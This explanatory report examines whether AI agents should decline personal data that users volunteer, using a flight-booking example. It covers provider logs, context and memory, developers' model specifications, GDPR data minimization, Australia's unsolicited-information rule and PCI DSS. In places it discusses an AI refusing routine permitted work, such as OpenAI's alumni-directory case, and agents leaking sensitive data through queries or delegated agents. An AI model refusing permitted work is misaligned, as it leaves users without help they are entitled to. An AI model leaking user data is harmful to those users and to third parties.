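# Should an AI agent decline personal data that a user freely offers?

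## What can an agent still decline once the user has spoken?

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that answers a user's questions and also takes actions for them, such as searching, filling in forms or sending messages. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, describe how the model works in a loop: it thinks about what the user wants, takes one step, checks the result and uses it to decide on the next step, until it has finished. The user sets the goal and the agent works out the steps, so the agent also largely decides which personal data to look at and where to send it.

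Users type identity numbers, diagnoses and facts about relatives into a chat box without being asked, and often the task needs only some of it. In January 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, published a report on agents called *Tech futures*. The risks it lists include agents processing more personal information than their instructions require, and the unintended use or inference of special-category data, such as health or religious data, which the law protects more strictly.

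Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights abroad for herself and her brother. In the same message, she gives her passport number, says she has epilepsy, names the HIV medication her brother takes, and includes her bank password to save time at the payment page. The airline needs the passport number, and knowing about her epilepsy might help the agent choose a flight. The medication is her brother's private information and has no bearing on a ticket, and no booking needs her bank password. "Decline" can mean at least five different acts here, and whether the agent should do each one is a separate question for each of the four items. Many of the answers depend on where her words have already gone.

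### The path of a message

Until the user presses send, software on her phone or laptop can still change her words, for instance by masking account numbers and passwords. A small model that OpenAI released in April 2026 can do this.

When a user presses send, the message goes to the provider, the company that runs the assistant. ChatGPT is a convenient example because OpenAI documents most of what happens next. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects the personal data that users put into their prompts, along with uploaded files, images, audio and data from connected services. This applies whether or not the model uses the data, so OpenAI has already collected all four items before the model starts to respond.

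The log is the provider's record of the conversation. (OpenAI uses "log data" more narrowly, for things like internet addresses and browser types, and calls the messages themselves "user content".) A chat stays in the user's account until she deletes it. According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, the company then permanently deletes it within 30 days, unless it has already removed identifying details from the chat and detached it from her account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. In the meantime, authorized staff and contractors may read content to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve the models, though users can opt out of having their content used to improve the models. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use.

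Agents tend to leave more data behind than chatbots do. In *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, Navaie describes an imagined home-energy assistant that by default logs every instruction and action, caches what it fetches and leaves fragments after deletion. The devices it controls also make their own copies. Navaie did not measure a real product, but he points out that travel planners run on the same cycle of planning, acting and reviewing.

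The model receives the user's message only after the provider's software has assembled the context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when generating a response, including the response itself. Context usually holds the developer's instructions, any stored notes about the user and the conversation so far, with the new message at the end. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that every turn re-sends the whole window, so a password typed in the first message is sent to the model again with the tenth. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the app has the model summarize it and replaces the original with the summary, which might omit the password but isn't guaranteed to.

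The model computes every reply, including a refusal such as "please don't share your bank password," from text the provider already holds. A refusal therefore cannot undo the collection, and it can add another copy of the password to the record if the model repeats it.

After replying, the assistant may save notes about the user to memory and load them into later conversations. In Anthropic's example, a user states a preference on Tuesday, and when she opens a new conversation on Thursday, the app inserts the note before her first message. Products differ in how they choose what to keep.

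The agent may also send data to an outside service, as it must to make a booking. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that when ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, if memory is on, relevant memories. The app's provider handles this data under its own terms. So if a user mentions epilepsy in a chat in March, ChatGPT could send that information with a booking in October, even if the user hasn't mentioned it again.

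Finally, the provider may train future models on the conversation. Users with personal ChatGPT accounts can turn this off in their settings. OpenAI leaves it off by default for business and education workspaces.

An agent's memory is separate from the log of its chats, though the two are easy to confuse. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories and OpenAI does not train on them, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Likewise, deleting what ChatGPT remembers about a user does not delete her past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*.

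### What can stop collection

To prevent collection, something has to act before the message leaves the device. This could be a filter, or a different form that sends the secret separately.

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which the agent operates on a remote computer, has a form of this kind. When the agent reaches a supported sign-in page, it pauses, and the user types her username and password into a secure form that passes them straight to the remote browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the model cannot see them and that ChatGPT does not store them. The password still travels to a computer that OpenAI's service runs, so the form protects it from the model, the chat and the log, but not fully from OpenAI.

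The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside services, goes further. Its *Elicitation* (2026) bars a service from using the in-chat form to ask for passwords, access keys or payment credentials. The service must instead send the user to a separate web page, and what she types there never enters the model's context or passes through the assistant's software. This prevents exposure, but the standard counts only secrets that grant access or authorize transactions as sensitive, so it doesn't cover a passport number or a diagnosis. The rule also binds only the service that asks, so it doesn't stop a user from pasting her bank password into the chat unprompted.

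Two arrangements limit what the provider receives or keeps. Some organizations have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which Anthropic receives the data but does not store it after returning the response. If the model runs entirely on the user's device, the provider never receives the data. In *Minding Mindful Machines*, an issue brief for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, Berrick (2025) recommends on-device processing where possible but concedes that it may not be practical when an agent needs a lot of computing power. In both cases, someone other than the model makes the choice before the conversation starts.

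### Five ways to decline

What remains for the agent is a set of acts that change later steps.

| Form of declining | What the agent does | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the task | Stops work on the booking | The reply, and everything the agent would have sent out | The log and the context |
| Discouraging the disclosure | Asks the user to leave such data out | What she types next | The message she has already sent |
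| Not using the data | Gives it no weight in choosing flights or writing the reply | The reply and the agent's actions | The data's place in the context and the log |
| Not storing it | Writes no note of it to memory | Later conversations | The log |
| Not passing it on | Keeps it out of searches, forms and messages | What outsiders receive | Everything the provider holds |

None of the five can undo the agent's receipt of the data, and none determines whether the provider trains on the chat. Discouraging the user from sharing comes closest to preventing disclosure, if the agent does it early. An agent that opens with "I'll need names, dates and passport numbers, and nothing about health or banking" may keep the user from sending the other three items. If it says this after she has sent them, it can only protect what she might send next.

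The acts also differ in how easily anyone can check them. An outgoing request is text, so ordinary software can inspect it before the agent sends it. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a family of systems that test each of an agent's actions against a fixed policy instead of relying on the model to follow it. They explain that checking the final answer is not enough, because an agent can also leak data through its queries, the details it passes to tools, the notes it writes to memory and the messages it sends to other agents. Memory notes are also fairly easy to inspect if the product displays them.

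Confirming that an agent did not use the data is much harder, because the words stay in the context while the model writes. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalized reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. Users could also easily mistake ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option for deletion, when it only reduces future references to a fact and leaves the original source in place.

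### Where the data came from

The user in the example supplied everything without being asked. Agents get personal data in three other ways, and how much they can decline differs for each.

An agent can prevent collection only when it would have to request the data, by choosing not to ask. The user can also refuse such a request, and the Model Context Protocol requires assistants to offer clear ways to decline or cancel one that comes from a service.

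An agent may find the data in the user's files. OpenAI lets ChatGPT read a connected Gmail, Calendar or Drive account to carry out a request, and a search of the inbox for the brother's travel dates could turn up a letter from his clinic. The agent can leave the letter unopened if it can tell from the outside what the letter is. Berrick notes that agents may decide for themselves what to collect for a task, and he wants developers to build in limits. One of his examples is an agent that takes screenshots to navigate a browser and can stop taking them while the user takes over to type her login or payment details.

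An agent may also infer personal data that the user never disclosed, so it has no disclosure to discourage. If a user writes only the name of her brother's medicine, for example, the model can work out his probable diagnosis as it reads the sentence. The agent can still keep that diagnosis out of its reply, its notes and its outgoing requests.

### Four items, five answers each

In the booking example, withholding the passport number from the airline would defeat the purpose. But the hotel search that the agent runs next doesn't need it. Whether to store the number is a separate decision. Saving it would spare the user some typing next time, but the number would also appear in every later conversation that loads it.

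The agent can use the information about her epilepsy without passing it on to the airline. Lost sleep can bring on seizures, so the agent might favour a daytime departure. She may want the airline to know in case she needs help on board, but the agent cannot infer that from her mentioning the condition and would have to ask. ChatGPT asks the user before it confirms a booking or makes a payment, but it can disclose data earlier, through a search or a half-completed form.

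Her brother's medication is different because he is not in the conversation. It is surplus because the ticket does not depend on it, not because it is his, since the booking also needs his name and passport details. The agent can leave the medication out of the search, the form and its memory without affecting the booking. Refusing the whole task because of it would leave two people without tickets and would not remove the medication from the log.

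The bank password is probably the easiest item for the agent to decline to use, store or pass on. OpenAI tells users never to paste passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation. The password is also the item for which a warning does the most good after the user has shared it. The agent can tell her to change it, and once she has, the copy in the log no longer works. She has no similar remedy for her own diagnosis or her brother's.

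## What do developers tell their assistants to do with volunteered data?

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents cover what the model should do in a conversation, for instance when a user types in her social security number. A separate privacy policy covers what the company may do with the user's data.

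OpenAI gives the most specific instructions on volunteered data. In the two most relevant worked examples, the company wants the model to use what the user supplied to complete the task. The model should not, however, send sensitive data to outsiders.

### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024 and the newest version on October 29, 2026. Both worked cases come from the October 27, 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the newest version with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice, although some of the changes he lists affect personal data.

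Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody in a conversation can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can override developer-level defaults. Users can override user-level defaults if they do so explicitly. The model may set guidelines aside on contextual cues alone.

Text from web pages and tools has no authority by default, so a model doesn't have to obey a web form that asks for a social security number. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company qualified this in October 2025: a model may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The form's request probably has that authority if the user has asked the agent to file an application, but probably not if she has only asked whether she is eligible.

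### The tax-credit case

In the first case, a user who wants help with a tax credit volunteers their income and social security number. The reply that OpenAI approves uses the income and never sends the social security number to an unknown site. Income can decide whether someone qualifies for a credit, so ignoring it would make the answer worse. The social security number identifies the taxpayer but does not change how the eligibility rules apply. Not passing the number on is the only one of the five ways to decline that the model needs here.

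In September 2025, after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI added a rule about side effects, meaning the effects of an agent's actions beyond the result the user asked for. Under this rule, the model should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible approaches and cause as little disruption as possible. Web requests containing sensitive user data are among the side effects it should minimize.

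An agent has to send text to fetch a web page, even when it is only looking something up. If it puts the social security number into a search query or a web address, the site's operator receives the number and may keep it, and neither the agent nor the user can take it back.

The rule allows some transfers. If the user asks the agent to file a claim with the tax authority and the form requires the number, sending it is part of the task.

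The tax-credit case is easy because the site is unknown and the number is unnecessary. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have overdetermined answers, so they are little help with difficult cases. The same criticism applies to this older example. Suppose instead that a well-known tax-preparation company offers a rough estimate without the number and a more exact one with it. The approved reply does not settle what the agent should do then, though asking the user first is probably best.

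In October 2026, OpenAI moved the side-effects rule from root level to user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do. The lower level seems reasonable for a user's own data. If a user wants a website to have her passport number and understands what she is asking for, the agent has little reason to withhold it.

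Her brother's data is a harder case. Mowshowitz found that when OpenAI explains what root rules are for, it now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A user's permission cannot override a root rule, so she presumably could not authorize the agent to publish her brother's diagnosis. But she might have good reason to tell the agent to send that diagnosis to his doctor. The agent would have to distinguish a proper disclosure from an improper one, and the user's authority over her own data would not help.

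The newest Spec also requires the model to treat its side effects as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. It also forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating the work. For example, if a user tells an agent to keep her number off a website, the agent can't give the number to a second agent that types it in.

### The alumni-directory case

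In the other case, a user supplies other people's phone numbers for an alumni directory and asks the model to reformat them. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation of the Spec. It reasons that the user already has the information, so the model reveals nothing new by reformatting it. The model should also assume that the user has the right to share it.

The user already has the phone numbers, so a refusal would protect nobody and would leave the user to reformat the list by hand. This is a good argument against refusing, but it applies only to what the model gives the user. The user has also given the numbers to OpenAI, which alumni who gave them to a college directory may not have expected.

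The assumption about rights fills this gap by leaving responsibility with the user. This is practical because the model usually can't check whether the alumni agreed. The assumption suits a club secretary updating a members' list better than someone who has pasted in a stolen customer file, but both might send the model the same columns of names and numbers. Demanding proof of permission every time would obstruct much ordinary office work, and a dishonest user could lie.

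The reasoning also covers only the task in the example. If the user next asks for the alumni's home addresses, she is requesting information she doesn't have, so OpenAI's separate rule on protecting people's privacy applies. That rule covers requests for private or sensitive information about other people. For example, the model may provide a public official's office phone number but should decline to provide a personal one.

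That privacy rule does not tell the model to object when users talk about themselves. A user who mentions her epilepsy, for example, has not asked for private information about anyone. The side-effects rule and OpenAI's newer guidance on context matter more for data that users share about themselves.

### Data the model has but should not use

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new part called "Consider context carefully". It covers what a model knows from earlier conversations, memories, files and tool results (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). It tells the model not to use or mention context "merely because it is available". The model should weigh how useful the information is against the risk that it is out of date, that the model has misread it or that it will reach the wrong audience.

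In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model about her pregnancy and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. She may never have said it was a secret, so the model has to work out from the audience that it doesn't belong in the message. OpenAI calls this "contextual integrity", after the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Mentioning the pregnancy could be appropriate in a private reply to her about diet or travel.

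The model should state its assumption or ask the user when a matter is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In one example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user first if a bill's bank details have changed. By the same logic, the agent in the booking example should ask before it tells the airline about the user's epilepsy.

The model should also keep what a user said separate from what it inferred. In the booking example, the user named her brother's medication, so an agent that wrote down a diagnosis would be recording its own inference. The model should not treat a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, which affects what assistants store in memory.

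OpenAI also forbids the model to claim that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something without evidence that it has. If a user asks an agent to forget her bank password, the reply "I have erased it" could mislead her, because the provider may still have the chat. The agent can truthfully promise only that it won't use the password again in the conversation.

The guidance calls for both tact and openness, which can conflict. In Mowshowitz's summary of one part, the model should work information in silently or naturally when it can. Cornelißen reports that the model should also answer questions about its use of context fully and accurately. An agent that quietly favours daytime flights for a user with epilepsy avoids an awkward remark, but she may not realize that her condition narrowed the options unless she asks.

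### Warnings and the user's decision

OpenAI's rules allow an assistant to discourage a user from disclosing data. In the 2025 Spec, the company commits to maximizing users' autonomy where safe and feasible. It prefers weak guidelines wherever possible, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

The 2026 version discusses a user's possible regret in more detail. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later wish she hadn't sent. The model can raise this possibility and help her reflect, but it should not act as if she has already made the decision it predicts she would eventually make. Mowshowitz reads the general position as being that the model should warn people about foolish choices and then let them choose.

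This would let the agent warn the user about the bank password but give it no reason to abandon the booking. The agent also shouldn't keep interrupting to warn about harmless information the user has chosen to share.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic leaves more of these decisions to the model's judgment. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm, along with access to information, creative expression, and people's welfare and autonomy. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

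Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally favour her autonomy over protecting her. This supports accepting what a user shares about her own diagnosis. It gives weaker support for spreading facts about her brother, because he bears some of the risk and did not choose to share them.

In another passage, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a highly ethical and effective professional would, which includes responsibly handling any information and access that people entrust to it. A careful accountant would not type a client's social security number into an unfamiliar website. Claude could therefore reach the same result as in OpenAI's tax-credit case by analogy, without a specific rule on web requests.

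The constitution also protects users from operators, Anthropic's term for businesses that build products on Claude. An operator can restrict what Claude does for users, but it cannot direct Claude to help with clearly illegal actions against them, including unauthorized data collection and privacy violations. For example, a travel company could not have Claude coax medical details out of customers for an unlawful marketing database. OpenAI's two cases involve different dangers, that the data might reach an unknown website or that the model might refuse a routine task.

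OpenAI argues that a model cannot practically work out every answer from high-level principles, and that trying makes its behaviour less predictable. A rule about web requests is easier to test than an appeal to professional judgment. But judgment can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, and volunteered data produces many of them. OpenAI has moved somewhat toward judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address.

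### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and under it a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, the education technology magazine THE Journal reported that month. If a user told an agent to withhold her passport number and a form required it, an agent following the code would presumably stop and report the problem. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

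Google addresses much of its published advice to users. In its privacy notice for the Gemini apps, it warns them not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see or Google to use to improve its services. Its policy guidelines for the Gemini app mainly describe harmful outputs for the model to avoid, such as dangerous instructions and harassment. Neither document gives the model a procedure for handling a medical history that a user pastes in despite the warning.

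### Questions the developers leave open

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets out a general procedure for handling data that a user volunteers but the task doesn't need. OpenAI's side-effects rule applies when the agent acts on the world, and its context rule covers whether a fact is worth using or mentioning. Together, these rules are fairly clear about what to do when a user shares a password or mentions a pregnancy, but less clear about when the model should interrupt a user who is still typing out details it doesn't need.

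Data about a user's relatives raises another difficulty. In the alumni-directory case, the model assumes that the user may share other people's phone numbers, and a phone number in a directory is not very sensitive. Information about a brother's HIV medication could harm him much more if it reached the wrong people. OpenAI's reasons for reformatting the phone numbers would also support reformatting a family medical history for a doctor's appointment, and refusing to do that would be unhelpful. But those reasons don't establish how much of the history the agent should keep for its next task.

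### Intended and measured behaviour

All these documents describe what developers want their assistants to do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the newest Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the Spec partly describes current behaviour and partly sets a target that the company uses for training and evaluation.

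Researchers can test models against such targets. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models adhere to their developers' specifications, notes that OpenAI's document includes examples of both compliant and non-compliant responses. A tester could try the tax-credit case by giving an agent a fictional social security number and recording every request it sends. The tester would have to vary the wording, the website and the length of the task to learn much, since a model might handle the published example well and still leak the number late in a long task.

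Cornelißen suggests the simpler check of asking the model why it personalized an answer. The model's explanation may reveal an unwanted memory but could be incomplete or wrong.

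## Does data minimization apply to data nobody asked for?

Data protection law binds OpenAI and Anthropic however they revise their own documents. Its main rule on surplus data is data minimization, which requires an organization to limit the personal data it handles to what is necessary for a stated purpose. In Europe, the rule covers data that people volunteer as well as data a company requests. It gives a company good reasons to keep its agent from storing surplus data or passing it on, but hardly any reason to make the agent refuse a task.

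### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing (Article 5(1)(c)). The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

Relevance and necessity are separate tests. The user's epilepsy is relevant to choosing a flight because it might favour a daytime departure, but it isn't necessary because the agent could book a ticket without considering it. Data must also be adequate, meaning sufficient for the task, and an agent that left out the passport number would have too little to complete the booking.

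Minimization depends on another rule, purpose limitation, because judging whether data is necessary requires knowing its purpose. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not later process it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists factors to consider before reusing data for a new purpose without fresh consent or a law that allows it, including the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the possible consequences for the person. If a user mentions her epilepsy for a booking in March and the provider reuses that information for another booking in October, the similarity of the two purposes favours reuse, but the sensitivity of health data counts against it.

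Article 5 does not exempt unrequested data. Minimization applies to all processing, which includes storing, using and disclosing data. A provider that logs a diagnosis a user typed unprompted is therefore processing it, and would gain little by arguing that it never "collected" the diagnosis.

*Article 25 Data protection by design and by default* makes data minimization a design requirement. By default, an organization must process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much data it collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores it and who can access it. After a user sends a message, the provider cannot change how much she disclosed in it, but it still controls processing, storage and access. Article 25(1) of the Regulation lets organizations take cost and the state of the art into account when they design their safeguards, so a provider need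 not adopt every possible filter.

Article 9 is stricter about special-category data, such as the user's epilepsy, and prohibits processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies. The most relevant exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. This consent must come from the person the data describes, so the user can consent to the processing of data about her epilepsy but not about her brother's medication. The exception for vital interests applies only if the person is incapable of consenting, and the exception for data that someone has "manifestly made public" does not fit what the brother told his sister. Read literally, Article 9 creates a difficulty for providers whenever a user mentions a relative's illness, which happens often.

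### Why consent does not make data necessary

Under Article 6, an organization needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, to process personal data. Minimization is a separate requirement, so it limits how much data a provider may process even if the user typed the data herself and consented.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that consent does not legitimize collecting data that is unnecessary for a specified purpose. In one of the Board's examples, a photo-editing app makes users turn on location tracking and uses the data for advertising. Photo editing requires neither the tracking nor the advertising, and the users' consent is not freely given because they cannot use the app without it. Nobody pressures the user in the booking example, so her consent may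 well be freer than theirs, but a flight booking still does not need her bank password.

Typing something also probably doesn't count as consent to everything later done with it. The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication that a person agrees to the processing. Someone who pastes in her password to save time probably agrees to its use on the payment page, but hardly to its storage in a log or its use in training, whether or not she understands those uses.

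The user can make more data necessary by changing the task. If she asks the agent which medicines travellers may bring into the country, it needs the name of her brother's medication to answer, though his data would still raise the Article 9 problem. If she asks it to avoid overnight flights on all her future trips because of her epilepsy, a stored note serves a purpose she chose. She keeps a good deal of control, since the rule limits only what the provider does beyond what she asks for.

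Courts can apply the necessity test strictly. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) summarizes a ruling on SNCF Connect, a French railway company that made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought tickets. The French regulator had rejected a complaint from the association Mousse, but the Court held that a company relying on its contract with the customer may process only data that is "objectively indispensable" to performing that contract. Personalized marketing did not meet this test because the company could address customers in neutral terms.

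SNCF Connect required passengers to give their titles, so the case did not concern volunteered data. But the Court's reasoning depends on what data a train ticket requires, which is the same whether the company asks for the data or the passenger offers it. If a railway does not need a passenger's title, it is hard to see why an airline booking would need information about her brother's HIV medication.

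### Australia's rule for unsolicited data

Australian Privacy Principle 4 (APP 4) deals specifically with data that an organization never requested. In *Chapter 4 APP 4 Dealing with unsolicited personal information* (2019), the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) explains that information is unsolicited if the organization took no active steps to collect it. The OAIC's examples include misdirected mail and a job application that someone sends without seeing an advertisement.

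In another example, much like the booking, a person fills in an organization's application form and attaches financial records that the form did not request. The organization should treat the form as solicited and the records as unsolicited. By analogy, if an agent asks for travel details and the user adds a diagnosis, the diagnosis is unsolicited. An empty chat box is less clear, since the user can arguably take it as an invitation to type anything. The OAIC advises organizations that are in doubt to treat the information as unsolicited.

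The organization must then decide, within a reasonable period, whether it could have collected the information under the ordinary rules. Those rules require the information to be reasonably necessary for at least one of its functions or activities. Collecting sensitive information generally also requires the person's consent. If the organization could not have collected the information, it must destroy it or remove the identifying details as soon as practicable.

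The main exceptions are:

- **Government records.** If the information is in a "Commonwealth record", which covers most of what federal agencies receive, archives law determines when the agency may destroy it.
- **Legal duties to keep it.** A statute or court order may require retention. A contract does not override the duty to destroy.
- **Unreasonable effort.** Destruction may be unreasonable if the unsolicited information is mixed with solicited information and separating them is impractical. Inconvenience or some expense is not enough.

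An organization that keeps the information must still follow the other privacy principles on use, security and access.

Chat messages almost always mix solicited and unsolicited information. The OAIC suggests that an organization can copy the solicited part into a new record and then destroy the original. This was laborious with paper letters, but a language model can quickly rewrite a message without the unsolicited part, so AI companies would find it harder than most organizations to argue that separation is impractical.

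APP 4 is weaker than the GDPR in one respect, because it measures necessity against an organization's functions or activities, which are very broad for a company that offers help with almost anything. The user's passport number would easily pass APP 4, and information about her epilepsy might pass if she consents. Information about her brother's medication would probably fail, because he has not consented.

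The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Unsolicited personal information* records an argument by the Centre for Law and Genetics against treating unsolicited information separately in law. The Centre said the distinction comes from paper record-keeping and does not suit computerized data. It wanted the usual privacy principles to apply to anything an organization proposes to keep or use. The GDPR has roughly this effect, and it seems the better approach for assistants, because nobody has to decide whether a chat box counts as a request for the diagnosis a user types into it.

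### Card codes and the customer's wishes

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a much blunter rule. It prohibits companies that store, process or transmit card data from keeping a card's three- or four-digit security code after the purchase it was meant for has gone through. The standard is not a law, and card brands and merchants' banks manage compliance.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can card verification codes be stored for card-on-file or recurring transactions* applies the ban even to encrypted codes. It also bars storage by concierge-style services that keep a customer's card details to reserve restaurants or buy theatre tickets for her later, much as a booking agent does. A customer's request or approval "has no validity" as permission to store the code.

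A company may collect a payment card's security code before authorization, but only card issuers and firms that support them may keep it afterwards, and only if they have a legitimate business need. The PCI Security Standards Council's *If an organization provides software or functionality* extends the ban on keeping codes to companies that store them for browser autofill or in password vaults. It does not address consumers who enter their own card data on their own devices.

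Where the ban applies, a company must remove the code from all its systems, including chat logs. The ban therefore requires more than the agent can do by declining to remember the code.

A company can follow PCI DSS's ban on storing card security codes without judging the customer's purpose. The code exists to authorize a particular purchase, and later recurring payments do not need it, so keeping it adds risk with little benefit. The same reasoning applies to the user's bank password, although the ban does not cover it. It does not apply well to her epilepsy, because an agent that remembers her condition could help her on later trips. A flat ban suits secrets that give access to money better than it suits facts about a person's life.

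The PCI Security Standards Council also advises merchants on card details that customers send unprompted. Its *What should a merchant do if cardholder data is accidentally received* (October 2012) tells them not to reply with the customer's original email still attached, but to delete the card details from the reply or contact the customer some other way. It also tells them to inform customers about secure payment methods in advance. An agent could handle the bank password in nearly the same way by not repeating it, directing the user to a secure sign-in form and continuing with the booking.

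### What regulators expect of companies that use agents

The duty to minimize falls on the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever determines the purposes and means of processing. For a consumer assistant, this will normally be the provider. If a travel company runs its own booking agent on another firm's model, the travel company will normally be the controller and the model's provider a "processor" working on its behalf. The model itself is neither a controller nor a processor. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the January 2026 report on agents by the ICO, the UK regulator, states that agents are not legal entities and that organizations cannot escape responsibility by blaming them for errors.

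According to the ICO, members of the public probably lack the knowledge to set up and maintain controls on an agent by themselves, so suppliers must see to this before they sell the product. The ICO also warns organizations against defining purposes so broadly that they cover everything an agent might do, and against giving an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future".

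The companies and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how to apply minimization. Many wanted users or organizations to choose in advance what an agent may access for each purpose. Others preferred to give agents more information at the start, because context helps them perform better and personalize their results. The ICO acknowledges that too little data would limit what agents can do, but it expects companies to develop tools to manage access.

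For special-category data, the ICO doubts that explicit consent will work unless people have a real choice. A service could give them one by working properly without such data and offering more personalization to those who want it. A booking agent could easily make disclosing epilepsy optional, because it can find flights for users who never mention their health.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, gives more detailed design advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). It treats an agent as a means of processing data, which a company must design or configure to use no more data than the purpose requires. In one example, a company needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list or ask the organizer about that one person. Asking the organizer answers the question without exposing the other guests,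 whether a human or an agent does it.

The AEPD also wants companies to apply minimization to each operation within a task. For example, an agent checking the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name. To send the email, it needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

The AEPD's advice on memory bears most directly on volunteered data. It says a company should make sure that a password a user gave for one purpose isn't available to other tasks that call for one. The company should also search stored memories for unnecessary credentials and delete any it finds. Users may need a way to switch memory off, which the AEPD distinguishes from prompting the agent to ignore what it has stored.

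The AEPD wrote this guidance for organizations and excluded domestic use of agents, so it does not directly address someone using a personal assistant to book a holiday. The ICO's chapter does discuss personal assistants, but mainly to point out that they could accumulate a lot of information about users and the people they deal with. Neither regulator prescribes how an agent should reply when a user volunteers a diagnosis.

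The *Consumer Finance AI Standard*, a voluntary standard for AI financial products from the American consumer organization Consumer Reports, covers personal details that users share in conversation, including details about third parties. Under its *Privacy and Data Minimization* principle, a product should notify users of privacy considerations before they share such details. It should not store those details or act on them in ways that could be harmful. The wording leaves unclear whether all storage is off limits or only harmful storage. A complete ban would make a budgeting assistant hard to use, because users would have to restate their income each time.

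### From a company's duty to an agent's behaviour

A legal duty on companies does not automatically determine how an agent should behave. A provider can comply partly through measures outside the model, such as deleting logs sooner, masking account numbers before the model reads them, or leaving memory out of the product. Discreet handling of every fact by the model also does not make the service lawful if the provider keeps all the chats for years without a good reason.

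The provider's duty under Article 25 covers the agent's behaviour wherever the provider lets the agent choose, such as what to type into a form or save as a note. For those choices, the provider can comply only by training the agent to leave out surplus data or by adding software that blocks it. This is a fairly strong argument that the agent should decline surplus data in two ways, by not storing it and by not passing it on.

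The argument for not using surplus data is weaker. Use is a form of processing, so the agent should not let the user's brother's medication influence its choice of flights. But the model has to read about the medication before it can recognize it as irrelevant, so some processing is unavoidable. Minimization is also a reason to discourage disclosure, mainly through a notice shown before the user types.

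Data minimization does not support refusing the booking, because the provider would still hold the passport number and the user would not get what they supplied it for.

The GDPR also does not apply everywhere. A provider may owe different duties to a user in Texas than to one in the EU, although it would probably train a single model for both. A general norm therefore also has to rest on the reason behind the law, which is that a company cannot leak or misuse data it does not have. That reason applies in Texas too, but there it has to be weighed against convenience and the user's own preferences.

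### Necessary for what?

The main objection is that data minimization depends on a fixed purpose, which a general assistant lacks. The designers of a payroll program can list the data it needs in advance, such as salaries and bank details. An assistant might help the same user with a tax return and a quarrel with her sister. If its purpose is "to help with anything", almost any fact could prove useful, so limiting it to "necessary" data would exclude almost nothing.

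Data that users volunteer poses a serious difficulty for the usual way of complying with data minimization. Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* (2026), recommends that before deploying an agent, organizations assess every field it can access. A procurement agent, for instance, may need a supplier's risk score but not the full litigation files. This works for databases, because the organization knows what they contain, but nobody can assess in advance everything a user might type into a chat.

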